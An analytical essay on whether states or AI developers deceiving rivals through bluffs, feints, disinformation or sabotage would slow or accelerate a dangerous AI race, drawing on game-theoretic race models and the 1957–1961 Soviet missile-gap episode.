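# Deceiving Rival Developers to Slow a Dangerous Technology Race

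## What it means to deceive a rival in a technology race

A capability race is a contest in which each side speeds up development of a powerful technology because it fears the other will get there first. States in such races have sometimes tried to slow a rival by deceiving it. They have boasted of weapons they did not have, fed false research to foreign spies, and damaged equipment so that the failures looked like accidents. Most of the well-known cases date from the Cold War, but people are now considering the idea again for artificial intelligence (AI), because many researchers fear that developers are moving too fast to make their systems safe. Deceiving a reckless rival to slow it down might therefore seem to benefit everyone, but it might also lead the rival to speed up.

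### Why fear of a rival costs safety

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) starts from the premise that a developer can build advanced AI more quickly and easily if it ignores safety. A race shortens the time available for safety research and draws money and people away from it. It also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for competitors to work on safety together. A developer may dislike these effects and still go along with them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how one company reduces its testing to release sooner and the others follow to avoid falling behind. They all end up with less safety than they wanted and in roughly the same positions in the race as before.

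Fear of falling behind is strongest when the winner might gain lasting dominance over the rest. Some expect the first country to build superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) to gain such dominance. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind.

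There is less direct evidence of how people behave in such a race than there is theory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose each round between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step. Unsafe moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised the chance of a setback if that player went on to win or tie. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that players would take more care at 90 per cent than at 60, and that players' general taste for risk would show in their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

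The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move, and players who had fallen behind chose it more often than players who were ahead. These findings came from exploratory analysis after the planned tests had failed, and the effect of race position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models. The players were also reacting to moves they had seen, not to boasts. Still, the result fits the worry that a rival's conduct can influence people more than the size of the danger does.

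Competition does not always erode safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can change the outcome. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists' judgements, proposed that developers form a jointly owned insurance company and use it to police one another. Anyone considering deception therefore has to compare it with honest ways of easing competitive pressure.

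*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December 2026 the best model with freely downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that the leading public American model had reached 93 days earlier. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that China's lag could grow to as much as nine months. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three leading American developers and dozens of strong Chinese ones.

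All such rankings leave out any stronger models that laboratories may hold in private, a possibility Raschka notes. Nobody can count AI capability from a satellite the way they can count missiles or aircraft. Rendall and colleagues add that even the available tests are imprecise and often fail to measure what they are meant to. Rivals therefore struggle both to detect a developer's lies about its progress and to trust its honest reports.

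### Bluffs, feints, planted disinformation and sabotage

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Military Deception* (2012), the doctrine of the American armed forces on the subject, treats deception as a way to change conduct. The deceiver misleads an opposing decision maker so that he does something, or fails to do something, to the deceiver's benefit. The aim is "not just to believe certain things". In a capability race the wanted action is usually that the rival slows down, turns aside or stops. Four methods recur, each shown here with an invented illustration:

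- A bluff is a claim to have more ability or progress than one has. A laboratory announces that a new model is almost ready when training has barely begun.
- A feint is a visible activity meant to draw a rival's effort in the wrong direction. A government opens a grand institute for a type of engine that its own engineers have already given up on.
- Planted disinformation is false technical or strategic information placed where a rival will find it and trust it. A spy proudly brings home a secret report whose main results are fiction.
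- Covert sabotage is secret damage to a rival's programme, often made to look like accident or incompetence. Machines in a rival's plant keep breaking down, and the director dismisses the maintenance crew.

Soldiers use "feint" more narrowly, for an attack that hides the place or time of the main one. In a technology race, a feint is a visible and often expensive act that points a rival in the wrong direction. Sabotage is the hardest to call deception, since a broken machine stays broken whether or not anyone is fooled. The deception is the false explanation for the damage. While the rival blames its own staff or design, it has no culprit to retaliate against, and it may conclude that the technology does not work.

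Secrecy differs from deception, though some theorists would not separate the two. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) summarises the work of the military strategists Bell and Whaley, who define deception as "the distortion of perceived reality" and divide it into showing the false and hiding the true. Their definition includes concealment. A narrower definition that excludes secrecy is more useful for judging races, because a secret and a lie leave the rival in different positions. If a government refuses to say how many missiles it has, the rival knows that it lacks the number and can investigate or bargain over it. If the government gives a false number, the rival may stop looking. Some cases are harder to classify. A company that stays silent while newspapers credit it with a breakthrough it never made has told no lie, but it benefits from a false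 belief that it could correct.

Open denial differs from deception because it does not depend on anyone believing something untrue. A state that restricts exports of advanced chips announces that it is withholding them. The rival may resent the controls, but it knows what it lacks and whom to blame, so it can protest, negotiate or look for substitutes. The state can also relax the policy publicly, as the United States did when it allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

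### The case for deception

A deception is stabilising if it reduces the pressure to rush, cut safety or strike first, and destabilising if it adds to that pressure. Defenders of deception can make a serious argument that some deceptions are stabilising.

The case for sabotage depends partly on the alternatives. States that feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage have sometimes resorted to preventive war, as Rendall and colleagues observe. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which covert sabotage is one step on a ladder from espionage to open cyberattack and wider hostilities. Honest diplomacy is probably preferable to sabotage in most people's eyes, but a government that believes it must choose between sabotage and bombing may accept sabotage if it could delay a rival by a year without killing anyone. Even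 so, delay has limited value. Diplomatic Courier's *The Dark Arts of Statecraft*, discussing the work of Rory Cormac, a scholar of covert action, describes states that keep trying operations with a poor record because they want to gain tactical time on problems they cannot solve.

Deception can also waste a rival's effort. The Joint Chiefs list the misallocation of people, money and material among its functions. Skilled people are scarce in a research race, so leading engineers to spend two years on a dead end can take needed labor away from the real work. This method has the advantage that it can work even if the rival is not afraid. However, a government that thinks it has found a promising new field may find new money for it rather than draw on its existing budget.

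The most ambitious hope is that the rival will decide it cannot catch up and leave the race or accept a limit on it. But in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players who were ahead tended to take more care. If that holds outside the laboratory, a rival would behave more safely if it wrongly believed it was ahead, whereas a bluff is meant to convince it that it is behind.

Gaining time makes the race safer only if the deceiver does more with it than get further ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an advocate of American leadership in AI, argued in 2024 that the United States could use part of a comfortable lead to work on safety. The same reasoning would favour a deception that lengthened the lead. Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner assumes the leader has good intentions, and they see little concern for the problem in the current American administration.

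### The case against

A bluff persuades a rival that it is behind, which is the belief most likely to make it hurry. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, when a competitor announces a breakthrough, other developers feel pressure to respond with their own releases and often cut short planned safety evaluations. A false announcement can have the same effect.

An exaggeration does not have to be aimed at the rival, either. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is currently racing towards superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story that China is racing comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. They suspect that some of these people and organisations exaggerate the threat on purpose, and they warn that if the story becomes widely accepted, China may feel compelled to start racing in earnest.

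A deception can backfire because the enemy believes it, as an example in the Joint Chiefs' doctrine shows. In 1944 and 1945, a secret American unit of 1,100 men staged 21 deceptions against the German army. In one, a weakened German division believed that a fake build-up of tanks opposite it was real. The German army commander concluded that American armour was about to overrun him, so he attacked first. An arms race moves more slowly than a battle, but a frightened government can reason in the same way.

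Hidden sabotage can be dangerous because the victim may misjudge its own strength. Rendall and colleagues describe a state that enters a confrontation without knowing that a rival has already compromised its systems. Both sides may then expect to win, though the weaker side might have backed down if it had known its true position.

When a deception is exposed, its victim wonders how many others remain hidden. Cormac's work, as Diplomatic Courier presents it, holds that a deceiver may even want this doubt, since it can paralyse an opponent. In a race, however, officials who want to go faster can cite the doubt as a reason to dismiss every reassuring sign from the other side.

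The damage deception does to trust matters most for agreements. Rendall and colleagues say a key issue is whether states could verify a limit on superintelligence and would tolerate the monitoring involved. Verification means checking by inspection, sensors or satellites that a party is keeping an agreement. A few lies need not ruin verification, as a defender of deception can fairly point out, because it exists for parties who do not trust each other. But inspection still requires some trust. The host has to believe that the inspectors are not looking for targets to sabotage, and the inspectors have to believe that the data they see are real. Warner (2019), in *A Matter of Trust*, writes that states use covert action to shift "patterns of trust and allegiance". A state that does this may make a later agreement harder to reach.

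The law of war permits ruses but forbids perfidy, such as a false surrender used to lure an enemy into a trap, because perfidy weakens rules that protect people on every side. By the same reasoning, the most damaging lies in a technology race would be those told through declarations and inspections.

### Four questions for every case

These arguments cannot be settled in general, because each depends on how a particular rival responded. Four questions help to sort one case from another:

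1. Did the rival believe it?
2. Did the rival slow down or speed up?
3. What followed discovery?
4. Who else did it mislead?

Believing a false story leads a rival to slow down less often than one might expect. The Joint Chiefs warn that a target may never receive the story, may reject it, may believe it but be unable to act, or may act in an unforeseen way. Even a clear slowdown is weak evidence that the deception worked, since programmes run late for many reasons and nobody can observe what the rival would have done without it. The rival may discover the deception decades later, when the race is over and the discovery damages the next negotiation.

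Deception can also affect bystanders, who are easy to forget. During an American deception at Brest in the Second World War, the Germans apparently believed in a nonexistent build-up of armour. Because of poor coordination, a real American armoured unit then tried to attack in the same area. In a technology race, the bystanders include allies, legislators who approve funding, and scientists who build on published results. Under the doctrine, commanders should keep deception out of the information they give the public to avoid losing its trust, but a government that bluffs in public cannot follow that advice.

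### Why the public record is skewed

Failures are probably overrepresented among the known cases of deception. President Kennedy described a similar imbalance in November 1961, to console the staff of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA): "Your successes are unheralded--your failures are trumpeted" (Kennedy, 1961, *Remarks Upon Presenting an Award to Allen W. Dulles*). A failed operation may end in arrests, an inquiry or a diplomatic protest. If the target never notices, nobody complains, and the Joint Chiefs advise that it is usually better not to reveal a deception even to one's own forces.

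Accounts of secret operations can also exaggerate their effects. People who ran an operation have reason to claim that it changed history, and colleagues who know better may not be free to say so. Cormac, in *Mirrors and myths*, argues that covert operations often work "simply because we think they work", and that stories about old operations can leave people assuming that more is going on today than is. Among the victims, the head of a failing programme may be glad to blame a saboteur, while a proud government may deny that anyone fooled it.

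Even the people who carry out a deception may not know how well it worked. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that finding a way to measure a deception's effect can be the hardest part of planning one, even though their planners have access to intelligence that historians see late or never. A budget or schedule from the rival's own archive that changed soon after the false information arrived is therefore better evidence of the effect than a memoir by the person who sent it. Without such records, historians may be able to show that a deception took place but not whether it slowed the rival.

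## What formal models say about false beliefs in a race

Historians cannot rerun a race without the deception to see what the rival would have done. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a partial substitute. A theorist can model a race, change only what the competitors know, and calculate how much safety they give up.

### Trading safety for speed

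Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Their race has four steps:

1. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
3. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.
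4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping all precautions adds at most one point to a team's score. That point rarely decides the race if capabilities range from 0 to 10, but it almost entirely determines the winner if they range from 0 to 0.1.

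Armstrong and colleagues then find the Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what teams know. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can gain by changing only its own choice. In the table, n is the number of teams, x is a team's own capability, and Δ is the gap in capability between the top two teams.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster | Range of µ |
|---|---|---|---|
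| Nothing, not even its own capability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) | µ < en |
| Its own capability only (private information) | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) | µ < en − e + 1 |
| Every team's capability (public information) | Δ/e | 1 − µ/((n + 1)e) | µ < e |

Safety levels cannot exceed 1. Above the ranges in the last column, ignorant teams take full precautions and the chance of disaster is zero. With private information, the chance of disaster becomes (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ). With public information, it becomes 1 − µ/((n + 1)e) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/((n + 1)eµⁿ).

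The formula for ignorant teams comes from weighing the gain from a small cut in safety against the loss. If a team lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing to a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster more likely, by ε. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en), so teams choose less safety when there are more rivals or more enmity.

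With public information, the leader takes as many precautions as it can without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. To win, the second team would have to set its safety level below the leader's by more than the gap. When the leader's level is Δ/e, doing so would leave the second team no better off than letting the leader win, so it does not try.

### Why knowledge can raise the danger

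For two teams with maximum enmity (e = 1) and µ = 2, the formulas give no chance of disaster if neither team knows either capability, a 33 per cent chance if each knows only its own, and a 42 per cent chance if both capabilities are public.

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's has to choose one safety level for every situation. It may therefore cut safety when it is so far ahead or behind that the cut doesn't change who wins. Once it learns its own capability, it can limit its risk-taking to when it is weak. If it also learns its rival's capability, it can limit its risk-taking to close races, where a small cut in safety decides the result.

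Close races are also more common than races between two weak teams. With private information, a winner is dangerous only if its capability is low, which requires every other team to be weaker still. When µ is large, the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/µⁿ. With public information, the danger comes from a second team close behind, and the chance of that shrinks only in proportion to 1/µ. For two teams, doubling a large µ cuts the private-information risk to a quarter and the public-information risk to about half.

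Armstrong and colleagues point out that more knowledge can reduce the danger in this model, since public information can be safer than private information when µ and enmity are both low. With two teams and both values at 0.5, for instance, the chance of disaster is 78 per cent with private information and 67 per cent with public information. Complete ignorance is still the safest, at 50 per cent. The model's results therefore seem to support secrecy, though Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can also hinder the trust that agreements need.

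### When the better team can lose

In that model the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, and a weaker laboratory sometimes makes the discovery first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the trade-off between safety and speed but let chance affect the result. They consider two states, i and j, whose scores are kᵢ and kⱼ. State i wins with probability

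e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ))

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718…, not enmity. The number m is the decisiveness of the race, or how reliably a small lead in performance wins it. If m is zero, each state has a 50 per cent chance of winning whatever anyone does. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55 per cent of the time at m = 1, 77 per cent at m = 6 and 98 per cent at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the race that Armstrong and colleagues studied.

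Learning the truth about a rival can have two opposite effects in this model. If the states discover that they are far apart, they compete less and take more care, but if they discover that they are close, both cut safety to gain an edge. Which effect is stronger depends on how decisive the race is. In a highly decisive race between bitter enemies, public information can be more dangerous than private information, as in the earlier model. In less decisive races, public information is safer. In one simulation, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public information becomes more dangerous than private information at a decisiveness of about 6.

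The reason is that a close race loses most of its danger when luck plays a large part in who wins. If the better performer often loses, sacrificing safety adds little to a state's chance of winning, so states that know they are close become careful quite quickly as decisiveness falls. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly, because much of the danger in that case comes from weak competitors taking risks. One part of the earlier result holds at every level of decisiveness: a state that does not know even its own capability is at least as safe as one that does.

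Decisiveness can change during a race, as Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much an extra year of effort would help. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government could forecast how long the work would take. It then spent heavily and went ahead with the first test despite a physicist's fear that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes a related argument about superintelligence. Knowing what it takes to build one might encourage a confident front-runner to race, while without that knowledge neither side can be sure of winning.

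A deceiver could therefore cause harm without saying anything about who is ahead. A laboratory that falsely announces that the path to a powerful technology is clear makes the race look more decisive than it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a state that doesn't see the race as decisive might still cut corners merely because it thinks its rival does. They also warn that hype about rapid, certain progress could add needless risk.

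Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the role of information with historical cases. In the space race, the rivals were close, and the United States launched a satellite four months after the Soviet Union's public launch in October 1957. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme and built six weapons by 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals. These cases fit the model, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, and there are other explanations. For example, South Africa may have avoided a race because it had few neighbours that could have raced it. In a summary for general readers, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager caution against relying too much on any one model, including their own.

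### A false belief, worked through

In these models, competitors either know the truth or know that they don't know it, and nobody can give them false information. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave voluntary disclosure and spying to future work. The example below starts with the published formula for two teams with public information, then adds a false belief. The effect of that belief is an inference from the formula, not a published result.

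Consider an example in which enmity is 0.8 and the leader's capability is 1.0. If the laggard's capability is 0.4, the gap is 0.6 and the leader's safety level is 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. The leader wins, with a 25 per cent chance of disaster. If the laggard's capability is 0.8, the gap is 0.2 and the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. The leader still wins, but the chance of disaster rises to 75 per cent.

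Now suppose the gap is actually wide, but the laggard has bluffed the leader into believing it is narrow. The leader drops its safety level from 0.75 to 0.25, which triples the chance of disaster. Its score is then 0.75, while the laggard could score no more than 0.4 even with no precautions, so the leader wins a race it was never in danger of losing. The laggard values the leader's success at 0.2, so the bluff also lowers its own expected payoff, from 0.15 to 0.05.

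Such an overestimate can occur with or without a bluff. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. American officials overestimated Soviet missile forces during the "missile gap" of the late 1950s.

The opposite error looks more promising. Suppose the gap is really narrow, but the laggard believes that the leader's capability is 2.0 and that it has no hope of catching up. A team sure of losing has nothing riding on its own safety level, so the result depends on what it does next:

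- If the laggard quits and the leader knows it, the leader can take full precautions and the chance of disaster falls from 75 per cent to zero.
- If the laggard keeps working at a safety level of 0.2, the level that Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula gives for a team so far behind, the leader can raise its own level only to just under 0.4. The chance of disaster is then about 60 per cent.
- If the leader does not know that the laggard has lost heart, it stays at 0.25, and the chance of disaster is still 75 per cent.
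- If the leader assumes that the laggard has quit and takes full precautions, but the laggard is still working at 0.2, the laggard wins by surprise. The chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

Discouraging a rival therefore makes this race safer only if the deceiver knows how well the lie has worked and uses the advantage to improve safety. Deceivers often lack that knowledge, as the Joint Chiefs acknowledge in their doctrine.

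The example also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let both states' precautions affect the outcome, the danger was greater the more the loser's precautions mattered, because each state then bore less of the consequences of its own carelessness. A real laggard might run hazardous tests long before it loses, so a lie that makes it hurry could do harm even if the laggard never comes close to winning.

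### Why a rational rival might ignore the claim

The standard objection is that a sensible rival would not believe a claim that is just as easy to make when it is false. In the example, a leader that persuades the laggard to give up can win with more safety, so it has a reason to claim a wide lead even without one. The laggard knows this and should ignore the claim. It might even take the claim as a sign of weakness, since a leader with a wide lead could often prove it.

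Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider the same problem for promises, asking how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A public pledge is weak evidence, because an aggressive government could make the same pledge and break it once it had the advantage. A signal is more convincing when an insincere sender would lose too much by sending it, and they give mobilising troops in a crisis as an example of such a costly signal. They write about a country's intentions, but the same logic applies to claims about capability. A working demonstration is more persuasive than a press release because a laboratory without the capability would find the demonstration hard to stage.

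This objection is strong against bare announcements but weaker against other methods of deception. A feint costs money, and planted disinformation is meant to look like a stolen secret, which the rival would not dismiss as a boast. The rival also does not have to be fully convinced. Patell and Guest argue that a modest increase in an adversary's confidence may be enough to keep it from starting a war, and a modest increase in fear could likewise make a government speed up. An official who thinks a boast is probably false may still fund a crash programme in case it is true.

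In the model, a laggard does better by hiding its progress than by exaggerating it, which made the laggard in the example worse off. If the gap is really 0.2 but the leader believes it is 0.6, the leader raises its safety level to 0.75 and scores 0.25, so the laggard can win with a safety level of just under 0.55. The chance of disaster is then about 45 per cent, compared with 75 per cent when both know the truth. Laggards that boast about their progress are presumably after something the model leaves out, such as money from investors or concessions from a frightened government.

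### When a laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies when states deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. It finds that whether a wider gap is safer depends on how hostile the rivals are and how capable the laggard is, whereas in the worked example a wider gap is always safer. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. If the rivals are highly hostile and the laggard is closer to the leader's level, the laggard cuts corners on safety to gamble for the advantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

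A capable laggard gambles because it expects to lose if it waits, hates losing, and has some chance of winning with what it has now. Once it catches up, it can hope to win without taking such a risk. A very weak laggard isn't tempted to gamble, because even a reckless attempt would probably fail.

Emery-Xu and colleagues note that this model assumes each side knows the other's capability, so it doesn't include deception either. But it suggests that a bluff meant to discourage a rival could backfire. A small exaggeration could make a hostile and capable rival think it is losing but still has a chance, which is the belief most likely to make it gamble. The bluff would have to be large enough to convince the rival that even a gamble was hopeless, and larger lies are usually harder to believe. The same bluff would be less dangerous among less hostile rivals, but there would also be less reason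 to attempt it.

Stafford and colleagues warn that honest help can lose some or all of its benefit. When competitors are avoiding the riskiest technologies, making those technologies somewhat safer can tempt competitors to start using them.

### Watching a rival over time

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses only once, so no team can reward a rival's restraint or respond to its cheating. Secrecy looks much worse in two models from 2026 in which the race unfolds over time.

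*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance a technology until each decides to stop for good. Every advance carries some risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When that risk is high enough compared with the profits, each firm wants to stop if the other stops and continue if the other continues. If each can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will follow.

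A firm that stops racing loses ground, and the danger continues, until its rival learns that it has stopped. If that delay is long enough, it can be rational for both firms to race forever, in which case disaster is certain. In one numerical example, this happens only if monitoring is so poor that the average delay exceeds fifteen times the average wait for a disaster.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider a firm that suspects its rival may be a type that never stops. Rational firms race until disaster strikes if trust is low, and are very unlikely to race forever if trust is high. In between, they may stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects of the other. Better monitoring can make matters worse in this middle range. When news travels fast, a firm benefits from stopping first because its rival will soon follow, but it also loses little by racing until it sees the rival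 stop. In an example where each firm sees about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational, speeding up the news first destroys the agreement to stop together. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only once the news is about four times faster still.

A firm might bluff that it will never slow down, hoping that its rival will give up. In this model, the bluff would lower the rival's trust, and a rival without trust keeps going.

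In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can change speed, pause and resume. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger begins when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it. At some levels of risk, self-interested firms can limit themselves to the pace of safety research without a government forcing them to. If each firm's newest capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before release, this restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that abandons it can build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

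The disagreement with Armstrong and colleagues arises because the models describe different kinds of race. Ignorance helps when teams make a single choice and would otherwise use their knowledge to decide when to take risks, but it hurts when restraint depends on each side seeing that the other is still holding back. AI developers release one system after another and react to one another's releases, so models in which teams act over time seem closer to their situation. That counts against deception, since false signals make restraint harder to see.

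Experiments have not yet settled the matter. In the race game of Fernández Domingos and Han, all players could see their rival's last move, accumulated risk and exact progress. Players who had fallen behind tended to take more risks. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI language models play the same game and added races with three to five players. Models that chose the unsafe option about equally often could still react differently to being ahead or behind, and recalling the rules well did not guarantee that a model could keep track of the race. These players also saw the true state of the race before each move. Giving some players false information about their position would test the worked example directly.

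## Soviet missile boasts and the American missile gap, 1957 to 1961

For several years, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his country was mass-producing intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), when it had very few. These rockets can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. American intelligence agencies forecast that he would soon have hundreds, and politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. In mid-1961 the Soviet Union had four ICBM launchers, and the United States was ahead.

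### From one test to "serial production"

Soviet missile claims built on two real successes. On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an ICBM, and on 4 October the same type of rocket put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. Khrushchev's claims then moved in small steps from testing to production. *Soviet Propaganda Treatment of the USSR's Strategic Rocket Capability* (1959), by the US Foreign Broadcast Information Service, lists these steps. In November 1957 he spoke of the "production" of ICBMs, and a year later he said that production was "successfully set up". In January 1959 he told a Communist Party congress that the country had organised "serial production", and in February he told an audience at a factory in Ryazan that industry had mastered it.

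Translation exaggerated Khrushchev's claim of serial production. A Soviet engineer visiting the United States explained that serial production was a stage between building prototypes and mass production. After the January speech, however, official Soviet translators usually rendered the Russian word for "serial" as "volume", and an American intelligence estimate later that year quoted Khrushchev as announcing "mass production". None of his production claims on the monitors' list gave a number of missiles, so there was no figure to check.

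### What Khrushchev wanted

In *The Cold War Through the Looking Glass* (1999), Khrushchev's son Sergei, an engineer who worked on Soviet missiles, recalls asking his father how he could boast of producing missiles "like sausages" when the country had no more than half a dozen ICBMs. His father laughed and said he was not planning a war, so the number did not matter: "The main thing is that Americans think we have enough". Khrushchev wanted to deter an American attack and have the Soviet Union recognised as an equal. Boasting cost far less than building missiles, and he wanted to spend money on housing and farming. He had already cut the navy's plans for surface ships.

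Khrushchev also hoped for diplomatic gains. In *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Horelick and Rush (1965) treat the boasts as an attempt to exploit strategic weapons politically. They compare what Soviet leaders threatened to do with what they could have done. The boldest production claims came in early 1959, while Khrushchev was pressing the West over Berlin with a six-month deadline for a German peace treaty. The NATO allies held together and the campaign faded, so the bluff gained him little over Berlin even while Americans believed it.

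Sergei Khrushchev does not include slowing American missile work among the aims he describes for his father. But the evidence about motives is thin. Mihalka notes in *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981* that little direct evidence of Soviet strategic objectives had emerged, so analysts had to infer them from statements, actions and weapons. Sergei was close to events, but he wrote four decades later and in his father's defence.

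### The forecasts and the missiles

Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* collects the declassified record of the missile gap, including a history by two CIA analysts and a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan. The first three columns of forecasts below come from the analysts' history, and so do the actual Soviet numbers, which were worked out later in the 1960s. All the Soviet figures are for launchers, which matter more than missiles in storage.

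| Date | Joint forecast, February 1960 | Air Force forecast, February 1960 | Joint forecast, June 1961 | Joint estimate, September 1961 | Actual Soviet launchers | American ICBMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | – | – | 4 | 24 planned for 1960 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | 10–25 (in September) | 4 | 65 planned for 1961 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | – | 38 | 159 in October |
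| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 75–125 | 91 | – |

The planned American figures are from the 1957 Atlas missile schedule, as given in Kaplan's chapter. The figure of 159 comes from an interview in Project Jukebox, an oral history collection. Judging by a comparison in Gresham, a popular history of the period, the United States later built about 1,000 Minuteman missiles, its second generation of ICBMs.

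In February 1960, American intelligence analysts forecast that the Soviet Union would have at least 35 times as many intercontinental missiles in mid-1961 as it turned out to have. By September 1961, analysts had satellite photographs and could correctly forecast the size of the 1963 force.

### Why analysts could not rule the missiles out

American analysts took the boasts seriously. After studying Khrushchev's statements, CIA officers Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow wrote a paper in June 1959 in which they accepted as fact that mass production of missiles had begun. Sputnik gave them a reason to believe this because it proved that the Soviet Union could build a powerful rocket, but it did not prove that the country was building hundreds of them.

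By August 1958 the Soviet Union had fired only six ICBMs in tests, which seemed too few for a country that was forecast to deploy 100 soon. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas missile, argued that the CIA must be missing tests. Over the following months, CIA officials reluctantly came to think that the forecast was wrong instead.

Inlow also estimated that a large programme would need up to 500,000 construction workers, yet nobody could find signs of activity on that scale. A working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites in early 1960 and could confirm only one, the known test range. But the U-2, a high-altitude American spy plane, had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union, so the missiles might have been there. Bird and Bird describe this as the problem of proving a negative. Ruling out a large force required coverage of every likely area, even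 though a few photographs could have confirmed one.

Even in June 1961, the CIA (1961) acknowledged that it relied much more on indirect evidence to estimate missiles than to estimate bombers. Khrushchev's claims therefore carried weight largely because Soviet secrecy kept Americans from counting the missiles.

### Why the highest estimate was useful

The forecasts followed the interests of the armed services quite closely. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) compare the previous year's predictions for mid-1963. The Air Force expected 700 Soviet ICBMs on launchers, the CIA 400, and the Army and Navy 200. The Air Force would operate the American ICBMs, and a large Soviet force strengthened its case for more of them. The Army and Navy, which were competing with the Air Force for money, came closest to the truth, but other officials discounted their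 forecasts, partly because their motive was so obvious.

Politicians had their own reasons to believe the higher numbers. Lanphier took his suspicions to Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator with presidential ambitions, who accused the Eisenhower administration of underestimating the danger. John F. Kennedy also used the gap against the Republicans before winning the presidency in 1960. He based his figures on estimates from intelligence agencies, which the agencies later cut, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

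President Eisenhower doubted the gap because he had learned that an earlier scare about Soviet bombers was unfounded. He could not explain his doubts without revealing the U-2 flights, which he kept secret from Congress. RAND's strategists, who advised the Air Force, were also misinformed. They tested their conclusions against attacks of 150 or 250 missiles, which they considered cautious assumptions, and did not know that some agencies expected only 50.

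Even people with nothing to gain from a larger budget had reason to prefer a high estimate of the Soviet force. Underestimating it might leave the country open to attack, while an official who overestimated it could say that he had been prudent.

### The exposure of 1961

On 1 May 1960, while the missile-gap question was still unresolved, Soviet forces shot down a U-2 whose main targets included suspected ICBM sites. The incident wrecked a summit in Paris, and Sergei Khrushchev believes that it delayed the treaty limiting nuclear tests by three years. The CIA history traces the flight directly to the missile-gap dispute, so the incident is one of the clearer harms that the bluff contributed to.

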